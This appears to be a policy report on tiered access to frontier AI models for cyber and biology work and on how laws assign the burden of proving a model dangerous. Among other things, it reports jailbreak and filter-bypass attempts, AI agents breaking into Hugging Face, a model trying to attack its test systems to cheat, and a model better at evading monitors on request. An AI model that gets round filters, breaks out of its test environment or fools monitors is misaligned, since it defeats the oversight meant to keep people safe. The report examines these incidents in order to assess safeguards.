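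The case for Fable rested mostly on attempts to break its filters. Anthropic reported that paid bug-hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. A narrower bypass, which led to US export controls three days after launch, showed that the filters could fail.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, as do Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anyone who fully defeats Fable's filters gets the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, so restricting access to Mythos protects those abilities only as well as Fable's filters do.

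Anthropic can give people some of Mythos's benefits without deciding whether to trust them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a particular result, such as a list of suggested patches, so the user can't ask the model to write an exploit. A malicious user could still learn something from a list of flaws in someone else's code, so Anthropic limits its own scanning product to code that the customer owns.

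In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its older scheme for security professionals. Existing members moved into the Specialized tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

### Access for biologists

The schemes for biology are smaller and less developed. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters but with its security filters on. Separating the two makes sense because a vaccine researcher has no obvious need for the help that the security filters block.

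Other professional biologists stayed on weaker models while Anthropic worked with the US government on an access programme. Anthropic later reported enrolling the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. An independent researcher without the backing of such an institution would struggle to get access.

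A developer should decide how much a biologist's credentials count based on which danger it presumes. Exempting experienced virologists gives up little protection if the developer fears that the model could coach a novice through making a known weapon, because virologists need less coaching. Their credentials are much less reassuring if the fear is that the model could help a skilled team invent a new weapon. Anthropic widened its biology filters in June partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers, so it can't rely on professional qualifications alone.

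### Staff as a separate tier

A developer's own staff usually get a model before anyone else. The company knows who they are, so identity checks matter less, but at that stage it has had less time to learn how the model behaves. A model used inside the company may also be able to reach the company's research systems or its own weights.

Before staff could use Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It encrypted saved copies of the model, in addition to the isolation and monitoring it had introduced in August.

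OpenAI tested Astra for behaviour that would make internal use dangerous. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results are encouraging, but Astra is better at evading monitors when told to, so OpenAI can't treat a lack of flags as proof of good behaviour.

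Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, which is reasonable because that work may find the problems the delay is meant to guard against. But Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It is due to last until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5.2, which had been publicly available for three weeks.

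Anthropic has closed its lowest access tier, the public one, to new models. It did the same with Mythos Preview in April, when it had no filters good enough for public release. If Anthropic gives vetted users the new models in the meantime, its choice of those users will matter even more.

The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) presents such measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards following rules he wants legislators to impose on all frontier developers.

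Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. The release pause is easier to check, because everyone would notice a new public model, but outsiders can't tell what would end it. Anthropic could fix this by stating how many jailbreaks or wrongly blocked requests it would accept. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls that line conclusive.

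### Who decides who gets in?

A company that controls access to a powerful security model influences which organisations can defend themselves best. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as a "differential access program" that limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. This description omits about 40 other organisations that also had access, but the best-known partners were not among the defenders with the fewest resources.

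Anthropic argues in its defence that a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who relies on it. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with organisations like these is sensible when access is limited, but it does little for a town's water company whose own system has an unusual flaw.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos at that point, at most a thousandth of the estimated need. The Defense tier has since opened Mythos to far more applicants, including individuals. Anthropic (2026) also offers open-source projects free security scans and has promised to provide engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

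Defenders outside the US have another reason to worry, because the US government takes part in reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized tier. When the government lifted the June export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations. Daybreak isn't available in every region either. A power company outside the US may therefore hesitate to build its defences around a tool that it could lose because of a US government decision. Government involvement also has a benefit, because officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out.

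Published conditions make the choice of who gets access less arbitrary than it was in April, when Anthropic picked its partners itself. But applicants still have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details about the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. An outside appeals body would help most at the highest tiers, where a refusal matters most.

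### Cheating the checks, and the price of passing them

An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A criminal can also buy or steal an approved account. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that physical keys disrupt the trade in such accounts, because thieves can't copy the credentials stored on the keys. Yubico has an interest in making this argument because it sells the keys, but the reasoning is sound. The keys don't stop an approved employee who turns dishonest from misusing their own access.

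Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. If vetting catches 90 percent of those, ten get in. That may be tolerable if they get only defensive help and monitoring catches most of them quickly. It is much worse if they get access to the Red Team tier, where Opus 5.5 performed as well as it did without safeguards. That risk is a good reason to cap the number of users and ask for more proof at each tier.

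OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them.

The checks reduce honest users' privacy. Anthropic may ask individuals for a government identity document and a live selfie, and it normally keeps all conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely related, because a White House order created a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government. But that framework covers sharing models, and is not evidence that officials read customers' conversations.

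Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the retained data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also developing a system that would let eligible companies keep the data in storage they control. That would help large firms more than individual researchers, who would still have to trust Anthropic.

### Do tiers help defenders or reduce misuse?

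Access tiers can't keep a capability away from attackers who can get it elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, people can use it without being vetted. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that government testers examined in July, still fell well short of the leading US models on full exploits. For now, gating gives defenders a head start, though its value depends on how they use it.

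Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are of high or critical severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

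Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's Italian report, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, says that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far, or about 7 percent of the flaws counted. The patch count may be incomplete too, but Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Verifying and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so giving more people the tools to find flaws could increase the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

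There is also no comparison group. The partners were skilled organisations with free credits and a reason to look hard, and some of them would have found many of these flaws with an ordinary model. Anthropic could learn more by giving the same code to similar teams, some using Mythos and others a public model, and counting how many serious flaws each team fixed within a month.

The evidence on misuse is thinner. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* summarises a report in which Anthropic describes misuse of Claude that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations. The article also reports that attackers tracked 42 European targets and breached 14. These cases show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but sometimes only after the damage has begun.

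Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is or whether it fell when developers introduced the tiers. To find that out, developers would have to publish how many accounts they remove from each tier and how many users it has. They could also pay testers to apply under false identities and report how many gained access.

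## What does the law presume about untested capability?

Companies can change their access rules and presumptions at any time, but a legislature can put a presumption into law, where it binds careless companies as well as careful ones. Courts and agencies already use rebuttable presumptions, taking a fact as true until the party it burdens disproves it. In many countries, a court will presume that someone is dead after about seven years without news. The family only has to show that nobody has heard from the person, which is much easier than proving a death. Anyone who disagrees has to produce evidence that the person is alive.

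Legislators who want such a presumption must choose an easily proved fact to trigger it and decide what evidence will rebut it. In the European Union's AI Act, the trigger is the amount of computation a company used to train a model, and the presumption is that the model is highly capable.

### The AI Act, step by step

The Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU. They have to keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life, and protect the model from cyberattacks. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

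A company can estimate in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it would need 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below.

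The company then has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate the computation before the main training run begins, so they may have to notify the Commission months before there is a finished model to test.

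With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission (2025) puts the burden of producing evidence on the company, which should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe the model's design, training data and expected tools.

The standard of proof is less clear. Under Article 52, the Commission rejects the company's argument if the company could not "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission asks whether the company has given well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Strong grounds for doubting the presumption might meet the second standard but not the first. A company with inconclusive test results would probably lose under either standard.

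A company can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission treats a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it has good filters, and counts the filters towards the company's duty to reduce that risk. Safeguards likewise count towards reducing risk in a safety case that assumes the model has the capability.

The duties also continue while the Commission considers the argument. If it plans to reject the argument, it has to send the company a draft decision and let the company respond. If it accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can reverse its decision if the company's information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong.

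In the official text of July 27, 2026, neither article is marked as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. EUbusiness reported in July 2025 that the duties would apply from August 2, 2025, and that the Commission could enforce them a year later. Companies with models already on the market would have until August 2027 to comply.

### Below the line, the burden moves

A model trained with less computation enters the systemic-risk class only if the Commission puts it there. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. They also contain a second presumption, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act,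 that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A company can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, if it has new and objective reasons.

The law can therefore treat two models with the same undetermined capability differently. The developer of a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train has the duties unless it can rebut the presumption, while the developer of one that took 9 × 10²⁴ doesn't have them until the Commission makes a case that they apply.

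### Is training compute a good trigger?

The main advantage of using compute is that it can be estimated before a model is trained. Companies plan and reserve computing power before a large training run, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this as the reason for requiring early notice. Capability tests come much later, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once people are using it. The amount of compute is also harder to dispute than the meaning of a virology score, although the company still supplies the estimate.

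But compute measures what went into a model, and some large models can do very little. The Commission gives hypothetical examples for a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech is above that threshold, but the Commission doesn't count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Compute alone would misclassify such a model, so someone has to look at what it does.

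Capable models that fall below a compute threshold are more worrying. Better training methods let companies get the same ability from less compute, and tools added later, like the scaffolds that put GPT-5.4-mini ahead of the larger GPT-5.4, may not count toward the training figure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

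Modified models are another weak point. As a rough guide, the Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as responsible for a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold makes sense for ordinary customisation, but removing an open-weight model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

Defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models creates a subtler difficulty, because the Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. Suppose a company now releases a model that is only as good as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI presumed in July 2025 could help novices make biological weapons. The company would have a good argument that its model is far behind the leaders, yet the danger OpenAI worried about would be the same. The Commission can raise the 10²⁵ threshold to keep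 up with progress, which would spare many companies from having to rebut the presumption but would also exempt more models of that kind from the duties.

Compute works best as a first filter that helps regulators decide early which companies to question. It is a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because the amount of help a novice needs to make a weapon doesn't change when someone trains a bigger model.

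### Disclosure laws and the exemption that California dropped

American states have mostly avoided presuming anything about capability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes several state measures, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as centred on having developers write and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to The Decoder. Both laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, but it only helps determine which developers must disclose. Neither law requires officials to decide whether a model is dangerous or developers to show that it isn't.

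Under SB 53, California can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework promised to treat undetermined models as dangerous, the state could hold the company to that, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

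California had earlier considered a rule much closer to a presumption of capability. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have exempted a developer from most duties only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer would have had to allow for a safety margin and for changes people might make after training. This test resembles the "sufficiently far below" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. But the developer would initially have judged for itself whether its model met the test.

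Lawmakers dropped the exemption, and the final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair objection to any compute trigger, including those in the laws California and New York later passed.

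### What Congress might do

Congress is considering several AI proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have required large developers to report serious safety incidents and limited the states' power to regulate how companies develop frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

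According to the commentator amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the proposal would require large developers to publish a safety framework, and auditors would check every year that they followed it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The government could impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models to relying on private auditors.

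Dario Amodei's outline of November 30 is tougher. He wants any law to include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and powers to pace the most advanced models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or third parties they license.

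Under the plan described in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in detail, regulators could use the second power even if the danger were not imminent.

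The two powers imply different burdens. To use the first, an agency would presumably have to find unacceptable risk through a set administrative process. Under the second, a developer whose model was above the threshold would have to show that it had the required safeguards. But someone first has to establish that the model is above the threshold, and for an undetermined model that is the point in dispute. If that burden falls on the agency, the model goes ahead. Legislators could avoid this by presuming, as the EU does, that a model has crossed the threshold once it passes a set of warning tests, unless the developer shows otherwise.

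Amodei's speed limit would apply without proof of danger. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The restriction would end after a set time rather than when evidence came in, although the agency could extend it. People would still argue about what counts as "significantly more capable".

| Law or proposal | Who has to prove what | Treatment of an undetermined model |
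|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations** | The company, that its model lacks high-impact capabilities | Full duties |
| **AI Act, below the line** | The Commission, that the model is equivalent to those above it | No extra duties |
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | The state, that a developer broke the rules on disclosure | Same disclosures as for any model of its size |
| **SB 1047, early drafts** | The developer, that it can exclude a hazardous capability | No exemption |
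| **FRONTIER Act** | Very large developers, that their frameworks are adequate; the government, that an emergency restriction is justified | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
| **Amodei's outline** | The agency, that a risk is unacceptable; the developer, that it has the safeguards its model's level requires | Depends on who must prove which side of the threshold the model is on |

Courts offer a further check after harm occurs. A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that complying with a federal law should not create a presumption against liability. Without such a presumption, a developer that passed every required test could still have to defend its decision to release a model whose capability was undetermined.

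None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. The White House accord that Amodei, Sam Altman and other executives signed in September is voluntary, and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction, and that states may move faster.

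### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suit it, and he repeated the charge in August (Fortune, 2026). The economic argument behind it is that large companies already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out.

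Putting the burden of proof on developers makes this worse if the proof costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose an assessment costs $20 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but half the money of a start-up that has raised $40 million. The bill addresses this by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive requirement, but the exemption also covers a small company with a dangerous model.

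For this reason, the details of the threshold are a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If so, it could cover many companies that are far from the frontier. Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Both could be right if the heavier duties start at a higher threshold or depend on revenue.

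Hot Air also claims that the available outside auditors are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Much of its case is insinuation, but a law that has private verifiers decide whether a company has met its burden needs rules on who pays and appoints them. Anthropic's June proposal included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

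A shortage of qualified reviewers can also determine the outcome of a case by itself. If the developer has to wait for approval and only three firms can give it, a nine-month queue has the same effect as a nine-month ban. The usual remedy is a deadline, but the rules must then specify what happens when a review is late. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a framework under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release, but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it ran out of time. Under that rule, an untested model would be treated as cleared if the agency was too busy to test it in time. Legislators could instead allow release only to vetted users when a review is late, which would give the developer some income while it waits and the agency a reason to hire more testers.
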